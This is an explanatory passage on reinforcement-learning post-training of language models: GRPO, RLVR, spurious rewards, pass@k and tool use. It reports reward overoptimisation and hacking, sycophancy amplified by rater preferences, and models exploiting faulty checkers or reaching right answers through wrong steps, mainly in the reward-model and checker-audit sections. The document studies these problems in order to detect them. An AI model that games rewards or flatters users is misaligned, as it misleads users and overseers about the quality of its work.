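Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct, is the better measure of new ability. Yin and colleagues pooled 90 problems from the AIME exams of 2024 to 2026 and drew 32 answers to each from a base model and its chat-trained version. On average, the chat model solved 11.7% of the problems with one answer, and the base model solved 12.1% with two. With all 32 answers, the chat model solved 33 problems and the base model 30, a difference far too small to show that chat training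 added new ability. On the 2026 exam alone, the base model solved 11 of 30 problems and the chat model 8. In mathematics, the gain looks mostly like elicitation of ability the base model already had.

### Qwen also improves under random rewards

A mathematics gain in a Qwen model needs an extra check, because random or incorrect rewards can also produce one. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using RLVR with randomly assigned rewards. Its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 points, according to the paper's first version. Such rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

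"Spurious Rewards" traces Qwen2.5-Math's improvement under random rewards to clipping, which limits how much a training update can change a token's probability. Random rewards raise each token's probability as often as they lower it, so the changes should cancel out. But with a 20% cap, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 50% can rise to 60%, which may tilt training towards what the model already does. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code without running it, and its answers tend to be better when it does. Training with random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%.

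In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the apparent gain to memorization. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Qwen completed none of the problems in a set released after the model. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced a stable improvement. They also found that the chat template, a fixed wrapper around each question, had lowered the starting score, so part of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the template.

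Later experiments suggest that neither account is complete. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the clipping bias is too small to be a useful signal, and found that random rewards also improved some Llama models. They propose that strong models produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. *Mirage or Method?*, a 2025 paper on logic puzzles and mathematics, found such gains for Llama on only two kinds of task.

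In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic arithmetic, so memorised test problems cannot fully explain the results. They compared versions of OLMo-2 from the end of pretraining and the beginning of mid-training, training both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version generated the answers, its best run improved from 2.5% to 9.5%, while the later version's best run improved from 13.5% to 80%. The average gains over 16 runs were only 0.6 and 4.5 points. Picking the best run also requires the answer key, so the 80% does not show what random rewards achieve alone. Still, what a model can gain from weak feedback evidently depends on its earlier training. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review, considers the explanation unsettled, partly because the studies used different prompts and settings.

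Yin and colleagues did not run a random-reward control, so it is unknown how much of the 7.6-point gain on MATH500 came from the reward model's judgement. Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of their results. Chat training also raised the score on Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, from 35.7 to 48.2, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues had found little sign that Qwen2.5 had memorised that set. Single-attempt accuracy also improved on the 2026 AIME exam, which is newer than the model. The result for chat is better supported, because all the runs started from the same model and the checker runs scored far lower.

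### When the reward model is wrong

A reward model can be right about most answers and still be a poor target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to a prompt, of true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2%. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a score for some irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. If only the third answer has that feature, with a score of 1, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula for the best policy then gives these results:

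| β | Average reward | Average true quality | Share of the worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% |

In overoptimisation, the reward keeps rising while quality first improves and then collapses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this in experiments that used a stronger reward model as the standard of true quality. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation also affects DPO and can begin before training has gone through the data once. A rising reward is therefore no evidence of success, and one that keeps climbing while fresh human judgements level off or fall is a warning sign. Developers can respond by stopping training earlier, raising β or collecting new comparisons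 on the current model's answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also lists merging several reward models and accounting for a reward model's uncertainty.

Flattery comes from the raters, whose preferences the reward model learns. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found people tend to prefer answers that match their own views. Training then amplifies flattery if the starting model's answers that agree with the user get higher rewards on average than its other answers. Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose half of the starting model's answers agree with the user, and raters prefer agreement 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. With β = 0.1 and nothing else affecting the reward, training raises the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 88%. To test for flattery,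 evaluators can ask the same factual question several times with different opinions attached and check whether the answer changes to match the opinion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a constraint that keeps agreement from rising above its level before training.

Padding is easier to spot. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetition and exaggerated style among the other signs. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the median answer on Arena-Hard grew from 613 tokens in the base model to 970 after chat training and 734 after mathematics training. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the chat model's score only from 79.4 to 77.0, so most of its advantage came from something else. Without this adjustment, padding can go unnoticed if the judge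 favors long answers.

The amplification that produces flattery also reduces variety, because any answer with a slightly higher reward crowds out the others. A user who asks for ten story ideas may get ten versions of one. In problem solving, the usual sign of reduced variety is that the gain from training shrinks or reverses as the number of attempts grows. Yin and colleagues' chat model shows only a hint of this. Its lead over the base model on the pooled AIME problems was 4.0 points with one attempt, 4.6 with eight and 3.4 with 32. Pass@k doesn't apply to open-ended requests, so developers have to sample many answers to the same prompt before and after training and compare how much they differ.

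## Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one or by executing a database query. In the simplest form, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. Developers sometimes add a small bonus for using the required format. Yin and colleagues found that a reward model can do about as well on mathematics. However, a good checker is harder to fool. The main limitation is that a program can check only some of what people ask for.

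### How GRPO works

Most of the experiments below use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforces answers that beat the prediction. GRPO does without that network. The model answers the same problem several times, and a program compares each answer's reward r_i with the rest of the group:

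A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

A_i is the answer's advantage. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage and within the same clipping limits as PPO.

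| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

When all eight answers succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success and one failure is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8. This is 99% at p = 50%, 57% at p = 10% and 8% at p = 1%. Most of the computation used on very easy or very hard problems is therefore wasted.

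The algorithm gives the whole answer one advantage, so a useless detour in a correct solution gets the same reinforcement as the step that solved the problem. Only averaging over many answers separates the two. The original formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) mentions a variant called Dr. GRPO that corrects this bias, and another, DAPO, that drops the drift penalty and changes the clipping to encourage exploration.

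### Do trained models solve new problems?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. As one training run progressed, the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

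An invented example shows how the curves can cross. A base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%. After training, the rates are 90% and 0.1%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But in 256 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving the second problem at least once, compared with 23% for the trained model.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes good reasoning more frequent but does not add reasoning that the base model could not produce. The trained models' solutions were already fairly probable under the base models, and six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. In contrast, distillation, in which a model imitates solutions written by a stronger one, extended the set of problems a model could solve.

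Guessing complicates the comparison because answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and picking at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to AIME 2024 problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 5 of 6 such problems (excluding an unclear case), and the trained model had one for 4 of 6.

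Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the guessing problem further in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They used a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K answers has both a correct result and correct reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each answer several times. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and overtook it as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 exam, which is newer than the base model. The two models differed little on MATH500,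 and the trained model showed no gain on Minerva Math, probably because the training problems all had whole-number answers and Minerva's often don't.

This reply depends on the judge, since a small model might reject a base model's sound but untidy reasoning, which would exaggerate the gap. Wen and colleagues checked some of the disputed cases by hand and agreed with the judge's rejections. The hand check by Yue and colleagues suggests less guessing on AIME 2024, but it covered only about half a dozen problems per model.

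Programming allows a cleaner comparison, because it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. On most versions of it, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR stayed ahead of its starting model even when both had many attempts. A second model, from another developer, did the same on the latest version, where its lead came from medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had earlier found no such lasting lead in programming, but they tested other models with other training recipes. The newer result shows that a trained model need not fall behind its starting model as attempts increase. It doesn't show what RLVR adds to a plain base model, because the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

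Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose a quarter of a model's solutions use sound reasoning, which reaches the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound reasoning does so 10% of the time. Overall accuracy is then 30%, and in a large group, sound solutions have an average advantage of +1.31 and unsound ones −0.44. Training reinforces unsound solutions that happen to be right, but it reinforces sound ones more often. This works only if the base model's sound reasoning succeeds more often than its unsound reasoning, and the difference shrinks when answers are easy to guess, as in multiple-choice tests.

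Standard tests leave little room to show expansion. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report in *MATH-Beyond* (ICLR 2026) that existing base models already solve nearly every problem in MATH500 and AIME 2024 when given 1,024 attempts. They assembled a benchmark of high-school-level problems that common open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail even with many attempts. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning also did poorly on it with 1,024 attempts each.

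That is evidence against expansion, though only from small models and the training recipes of the time. If a later model solves such problems, a fair comparison would draw new answers from both models, since a base model that failed 1,024 times may still succeed when sampled again.

### A controlled experiment

Part of the difficulty is that nobody outside the developer knows what a base model saw in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, a December 2025 paper from Carnegie Mellon University, removes this uncertainty by training models from scratch on synthetic problems. Each is an arithmetic word problem about, say, the animals in several zoos, and its difficulty is the number of operations needed to solve it.

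The researchers pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. A program checked each solution and counted it as correct only if every step was right. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the base model solved nearly all problems in the pretraining range, some of those with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none of those with 15 to 20. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on about 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges.

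On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt but never raised pass@128, whichever range the training problems came from. On harder problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when training used problems just beyond the pretraining range. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had covered. When the training problems were too easy or too hard, the reward soon stopped improving. This is unsurprising because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, and most groups would have been all correct or all wrong.

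The Carnegie Mellon researchers think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. Familiar mathematics and programming tests cover material that is common in pretraining data, and RLVR mostly improves reliability on those tests. Studies that found RLVR expanded capability tended to use tasks with little coverage in pretraining.

A second set of experiments tested whether skill carries over to a new context. In pretraining, the model saw zoo problems of every difficulty but only two-operation school problems. Reinforcement learning then used both contexts equally, at every difficulty. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model did not learn to solve harder ones. At 1%, it learned to solve even school problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 improved by up to 60%.

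The 1% figure isn't a general threshold. In another run, school problems made up only 0.1% of pretraining but covered every level of difficulty, and the model transferred well even when reinforcement learning included no school problems. The content of the examples evidently matters as well as their number.

The same researchers tested mid-training by dividing a fixed compute budget between worked solutions and reinforcement learning. They counted two operations per parameter for generating each token, two for comparing the result with the original model and six for the update. A token of reinforcement learning therefore takes 10/6 as much compute as a token of mid-training. With six answers of up to 2,048 tokens each, one problem can take as much compute as 20,480 tokens of mid-training.

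Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending 80% of the budget on mid-training gave the best first-attempt accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while spending 80% on reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy on those with 15 to 20. At budgets equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. Mid-training therefore seems to help partly by saving compute when compute is scarce.

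A synthetic setting like this can show that expansion is possible and which conditions favour it, but not how often those conditions hold in practice. Its harder problems only need more of the same four arithmetic operations, whereas a hard problem in real mathematics may need an idea that appears nowhere in the model's solutions. A developer also can't easily say what share of a web corpus counts as exposure to contract law, or what the legal equivalent of a two-operation problem would be. To find out whether practice at arithmetic helps with history, researchers need models trained on ordinary text, because a 100-million-parameter model with a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens can't show this.

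### Transfer between domains

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, built more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on one category at a time and tested it on others. These are some of the results, as percentages:

| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
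| Algorithmic tasks | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Algorithmic tasks | Arithmetic | 29.6 | 45.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Logic | Pattern puzzles | 11.6 | 24.9 |
| Algebra | Algorithmic tasks | 13.5 | 20.7 |
| Algebra | Visual puzzles written as text | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |

Training on algorithmic tasks raised the model's algebra score by 29.1 points and its geometry score by 22.3. Stojanovski and colleagues interpret such gains as evidence of general reasoning skills, but some of the improvement may have come from learning the correct answer format, which training also rewarded. The reward jumped at the start of each run as the model learned the format. The starting geometry score of 0.8% could reflect answers that the checking program couldn't read as well as problems the model couldn't solve.

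Results on outside benchmarks were less impressive. Training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems raised Qwen's score on the MATH benchmark from 48.5% to 58.2%, but a Llama model of the same size gained only 1.1 points. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, both gained 0.5 points, well within the margin of error. Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when trained with random rewards, so the Llama result is probably a more reliable measure of how much the training carried over.

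Training on some tasks also helped with unseen tasks in the same category. In games, the score rose from zero to 3.3%, which Stojanovski and colleagues consider a sign of entirely new ability. With 50 test problems and three runs, 3.3% is five correct answers out of 150.

Zhu and colleagues wanted to guarantee that a trained model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind would not fall below a stated figure. That figure is the model's accuracy on the training problems minus a penalty of roughly √(0.35 b/m), where b is the number of bits needed to describe the changes to the model and m is the number of training problems. To keep b small, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model normally and then taught a copy to imitate it by adjusting just 3,984 numbers, each limited to five values. In mathematics, these changes took 7,726 bits to describe, which with 456,285 training problems gives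 a penalty of about 8 percentage points.

The copies kept 84–97% of the trained models' accuracy, and the guaranteed figures were 9 to 51 points above the base model in the four domains tested. Zhu and colleagues describe this as new capability, but the changes take up less than a kilobyte. By Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure, a gain that fits in so little space draws mostly on what the base model already contains.

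They then tested each copy in the other three domains, again subtracting a penalty to get a guaranteed score. Nine of the twelve combinations beat the base model. Mathematics was the best training domain, with gains in all three other domains and the largest, 25.9 points, on general-knowledge questions. Mathematics scores benefited least from training in other domains. Their best gain was 4.1 points, and training on database queries left the guaranteed mathematics score 4.0 points below the base model's. The penalty is about 2.4 points at their sample sizes, so the measured drop would have been nearer 1.6. On database queries, no copy trained on another domain had a guaranteed accuracy above 13%, although the best gained 7.7 points over the base model.

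Format could also account for some of this pattern. The mathematics and general-knowledge checkers both looked for the answer in a typeset box, while the database checker required special tags. A model that learned to box its answers in mathematics would score higher on general knowledge even if its knowledge had not improved. Boxing answers would not help with database queries, so the gain there probably has another cause. Re-scoring the stored answers with a program that is more tolerant of format, as Lyu did for multiple-choice tests, would show how much of the transfer remains once format is discounted.

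### Diminishing returns on compute

RLVR eventually stops helping even within its own domain. Khatri and colleagues studied how quickly this happens in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Every 100 training steps they measured the average success rate on 1,000 problems of the same kind as the training problems, with 16 answers to each. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

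R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, a run with R₀ = 30%, A = 60%, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours would reach 45% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 57.3% after 100,000 and 59.7% after a million. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 12.3 points and the second adds 2.4.

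The formula separates changes that raise the performance ceiling from changes that only help the model reach it sooner. Comparing two recipes early in training can mislead, because the one that improves faster may have the lower ceiling. Developers can fit the curve to a short run and estimate both the ceiling and the speed of improvement before paying for a long run.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and that model size had the largest effect. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters outperformed an 8-billion-parameter dense model while using one-sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. When training combined mathematics and code, each domain still followed its own S-shaped curve. The plateau is therefore specific to a particular model, recipe and set of problems. One likely cause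 is that, under GRPO, a model that improves on a fixed set of problems gets more and more groups in which every answer is correct.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau appears late, far beyond the compute that most researchers can afford. Before that, a simpler law works about as well, in which each multiplication of compute adds the same number of points:

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C/C_ref)

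Shen and colleagues fitted this kind of law to chess. On average, both formulas explained over 99% of the variation in the runs they were fitted to. Extrapolation up to twice the compute was highly reliable in mathematics but noisier in coding and planning.

The two laws make very different predictions further out. The straight line can't continue forever, because a success rate can't exceed 100%, but any ceiling estimated from a run that hasn't begun to level off should have a wide margin of error. Neither curve measures expansion, because both track average success on familiar kinds of problem, which can rise while pass@k stays the same.

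### Choosing problems and spotting failures

The Carnegie Mellon researchers recommend training on problems that the model fails on its first attempt but solves within k attempts. A developer might sample 64 answers to each candidate problem and discard the problems for which none or nearly all of the answers are correct. The developer has to repeat this selection during training because, as the model improves, some problems that were too hard become solvable and others become too easy.

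Stojanovski and colleagues used a program to raise the difficulty automatically as a model learned to spell words backwards. Training began with three-letter words, and the program lengthened them whenever the model's success rate passed 70% over 20 training steps. The model learned faster than one given words of all lengths from the start, and it ended up better even on the longest words.

If the model fails every candidate problem in every sample, it needs something other than more reinforcement learning. Sampling more answers per problem helps a little. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has an 8% chance of containing both right and wrong ones. A group of 64 has a 47% chance but takes eight times the compute to generate. For problems further out of reach, worked solutions in mid-training or easier versions of the same problem are usually a better use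 of compute.

If the reward stays flat from the beginning, the problems are usually too easy (many groups are all correct) or too hard (many groups are all wrong). If the reward rises while pass@k falls on held-out problems, the model is becoming reliable on some problems by abandoning approaches that solved others.

A model can also learn to reach right answers through wrong steps. If a program can check the steps, developers can include them in the reward. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, rewarding correct steps as well as the final answer raised first-attempt accuracy by 4–5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. One of the best reward mixtures gave the final answer only 20% of the weight. Most real tasks have no program that can check the steps, so developers have to read samples of successful answers or use another model to judge them.

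Researchers need to audit the checker on the model's own answers, because during training the model will find and repeat wrong answers that the checker accepts. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, where a model must disprove false mathematical statements by giving counterexamples. A language model had written the checking programs. One of the researchers reviewed 177 decisions and found 4 doubtful, including 2 false acceptances out of 101.

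Their experiment also shows a failure that can't be seen in the training reward. They first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate counterexamples and then applied GRPO, comparing two rewards. One gave credit only for a valid counterexample, while the other gave partial credit for meeting some of the conditions and deducted points for giving up. They also showed each model 347 true theorems and asked whether each was true.

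| Model | Valid counterexample, 1 attempt | Valid counterexample, 8 attempts | True theorems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 49% | 27% |
| After imitation | 35% | 64% | 0% |
| After GRPO, partial credit | 50% | 68% | 34% |
| After GRPO, valid answers only | 50% | 67% | 65% |

Imitation gave most of the gain in pass@8, and GRPO mainly made the first attempt more reliable. But the imitation data contained only false statements, and the model learned to offer a counterexample to everything. GRPO corrected this much better when it rewarded only valid answers than when it also gave partial credit. Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference to the partial credit, which rewards a plausible-looking counterexample even when it fails. The two versions scored almost the same on the task itself, so only the test on true theorems revealed the problem.

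## Giving the model tools

A language model by itself can't look up today's weather or send an email, and it often gets long calculations wrong. Developers get around this by connecting it to other programs. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function that runs outside the model and that the model uses by writing the function's name and inputs. The model still only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, runs the function.

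### One tool call, and then a loop

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to use a Python interpreter. One of their example problems concerns a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, with all its corners on a circle of radius a + b. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, for which such a polygon exists.

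The model began by reasoning in text. Writing x for a/(a + b), it worked out that the sides fit around the circle exactly when

m × arcsin(x/2) + n × arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

The model had no formula for x, so it wrote a short Python program between two markers. For each of the 10,000 pairs, the program tests whether the left side minus π changes sign as x varies, which would mean a solution exists. The harness ran the program and inserted its output, 940, into the text between two other markers. The model then continued from the longer text and correctly answered 940.

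The harness has to stop the model as soon as the tool call is complete. Otherwise the model would predict the interpreter's output and write a plausible but invented number. Developers often exclude returned text from the training loss so that the model doesn't learn to write tool results itself.

An agent repeats this cycle. In the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, the prompt describes a single search tool and tells the model to write a thought followed by either a search query or a final answer. If the model writes a query, the harness adds the best-matching paragraph to the text and runs the model again. To find the nationality of a film's director, the model first searches for the film, reads the director's name in the result, and uses it in a second query. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches its search limit.

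### What different tools add

A calculator or code interpreter lets a model compute exactly. Other tools check the model's work, such as software tests or Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They let the model discard a wrong attempt early instead of building on it.

Search engines and databases add information that the model never learned or can't recall reliably, including anything that happened after its training.

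External memory, such as a file or a table, lets a system keep more than its context can hold, because the model needs to read back only the relevant part at each step. The list of visited places in Gai and colleagues' route-finding harness is a small example.

Other tools act on the world by sending an email, booking a ticket or moving a robot's arm. Unlike a bad calculation, a bad action may be impossible to undo. A tool can belong to more than one of these groups. Wang and colleagues point out that a database query can calculate a value, read a record or change one.

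Wang and colleagues found little benefit from tools in translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis. No ordinary program does these jobs well, so the tool would usually be another neural network, often weaker than the model calling it.

### Teaching a model to use them

The easiest method is prompting. Developers put descriptions of the tools in the model's context, perhaps with a few examples. This works immediately with a new tool and changes no parameters. Wang and colleagues describe it as practical for about five to ten tools. With hundreds, a separate search step usually selects the most relevant descriptions first. Contexts have grown since 2024 and can hold more descriptions, but each one takes up room and adds another tool the model could choose by mistake.

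A model can learn to use tools by imitation, training on examples written by people, a stronger model or the model itself. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early case, Toolformer, in which a model inserted tool calls into ordinary text, kept the ones that proved useful and trained on the result. A model learns the format of a call quickly this way, but the examples may not show it when a call is unnecessary or what to do when one fails.

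Reinforcement learning lets the model try tool calls and rewards correct final answers. It often follows a short stage of imitation. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) describes the ReTool recipe as starting with 2,000 mathematics solutions that contain code. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model trained by imitation made fewer than one working tool call per attempt at an arithmetic puzzle. Reinforcement learning raised this to about one, and accuracy rose too. Problems that the model failed in all 16 sampled attempts gave it little to learn from, as in RLVR without tools.

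Rewarding tool use directly can destabilise training. Lin and Xu noticed that their model usually reasoned in text first and ran code only near the end, so they tried a small bonus for correct answers that used code early, but training collapsed. GRPO-type algorithms compare each reward with the rest of its group, which can turn a tiny bonus into a large signal. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are correct, and the four that used code early earn 1.01 instead of 1. The mean is 1.005 and the standard deviation 0.005, so the early ones get an advantage of +1 and the late ones −1, the same penalty the late ones would get if they had been wrong.

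Lin and Xu solved this by calculating the advantage from correctness alone and then adjusting it by no more than a set fraction. The model then made its first tool call about 1,000 tokens into the answer instead of about 4,000, and the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME exam stayed about the same, so the number of tool calls is a poor measure of how much the tool helps.

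### The argument that tools expand what a model can do

Lin and Xu also offer a proof that tools give a model abilities it otherwise lacks. They start from an earlier theorem that RLVR can't teach a model to write any text to which the starting model gave zero probability. Since nearly every text has some probability, they also count only the texts a model writes with a probability of at least ε.

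The construction uses a function that returns m random bits for each input, always the same bits for the same input. Cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256 behave much like this. A model that can call the function gets the right bits every time. A model without access can only guess, with a success rate of 2^(−m), which is about one in a million for 20 bits and one in 10^77 for 256. If the models are otherwise identical, the text-only model is far less likely to produce the solution, so some threshold ε lies between the two models' probabilities.

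Lin and Xu's theorem also states that every text above the threshold for the text-only model stays above it for the model with tools. They argue that the model with tools could simply never call the tool, but this only shows that the text's probability stays above zero. Suppose ε is 1% and the text-only model writes a certain solution 2% of the time. If the model with tools makes a call in 90% of its attempts, it may write that solution only 0.2% of the time, which is below the threshold. If it never called the tool, it could stay above the threshold, but it would gain nothing from having the tool.

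If the harness switches the tool off for half of all attempts, every text keeps at least half the probability it had under the text-only model, and the system still benefits from the tool in the other half. At worst, it needs twice as many attempts to match the text-only model.

The construction also matters little in practice by itself, since few people want a language model to guess hash values. Real hash functions aren't random, so a model could in principle compute one step by step in text, given enough room.

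Lin and Xu's second argument is about that room, which they measure as a token budget, B, covering the prompt, the model's output and everything that passes to and from the tool. A loop in a program takes a few dozen tokens whether it runs ten times or ten million times, while a model that carries out the loop in text has to write something for every step. A large enough problem will therefore exceed any budget if the model works through it in text. In the polygon example, even 20 tokens per pair would come to 200,000 tokens, about 12 times the limit in their experiments.

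This argument is more useful, but it also has limits. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 linear equations. Unless its million coefficients were in a file, they would fill most token budgets before either model started. The theorem also compares strategies, not problems, so a text-only model that can't check 10,000 pairs may still find a shorter route. For example, a page of algebra is enough to count the 940 polygon pairs. A strategy also counts as feasible if the model has any chance of using it, so the theorem doesn't show how often a real model will write the right program.

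### What happened in the experiment

To test the idea, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B with the interpreter on 10,000 mathematics problems. They then drew 256 answers per problem, each limited to 16,384 tokens, from this model and from a text-only one. The test problems came from two AIME exams and from the 512 hardest suitable problems in Omni-MATH, a collection at olympiad level. These are the pass rates on the 2025 exam and the Omni-MATH problems:

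| Attempts | AIME 2025, text only | AIME 2025, with tool | Omni-MATH, text only | Omni-MATH, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| 16 | 76.1% | 91.2% | 55.7% | 72.3% |
| 256 | 86.7% | 96.7% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

The curves don't cross, unlike those Yue and colleagues found for RLVR without tools. About 79 Omni-MATH problems (15.4% of the set) were solved only by the model with the interpreter, and about 9 (1.8%) only by the text-only model, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The AIME result is much weaker because the difference after 256 attempts is three problems out of 30.

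It is unclear whether the two models had equal training. Lin and Xu trained a text-only version on the same problems with the same algorithm, but they may not have used it in this comparison. They describe the model with the tool as trained by reinforcement learning and label the other only "Qwen3 8B". In the appendix, where they list the pass rates, they don't state whether the text-only model had the extra training. If it didn't, some of the 15-point gap on a single attempt probably came from reinforcement learning. The gap at 256 attempts is harder to explain that way, because RLVR alone has seldom raised pass rates at such high numbers of attempts. Even so, training may have contributed by teaching the model to finish within the token limit. Testing the original Qwen3-8B with the interpreter would help separate the effect of the tool from that of the training.

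The interpreter can also make it easier to reach a right answer without sound reasoning. Another of Lin and Xu's examples asks for the largest λ such that, for any positive coefficients, at least one of two related cubic polynomials has a root a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. The model tried several cases in code and gave the correct answer, √3. Lin and Xu describe the rest of its answer as a turn towards rigorous proof, but the proof is wrong. In it, the model claims that |b|/|a| is at least √3 for every non-real root of the first polynomial. That polynomial can be z³ + 3z² + 3.01z + 1.01, whose non-real roots, −1 ± 0.1i, have a ratio of only 0.1. Wen and colleagues' stricter measure, which also checks the reasoning, might give a different gap.

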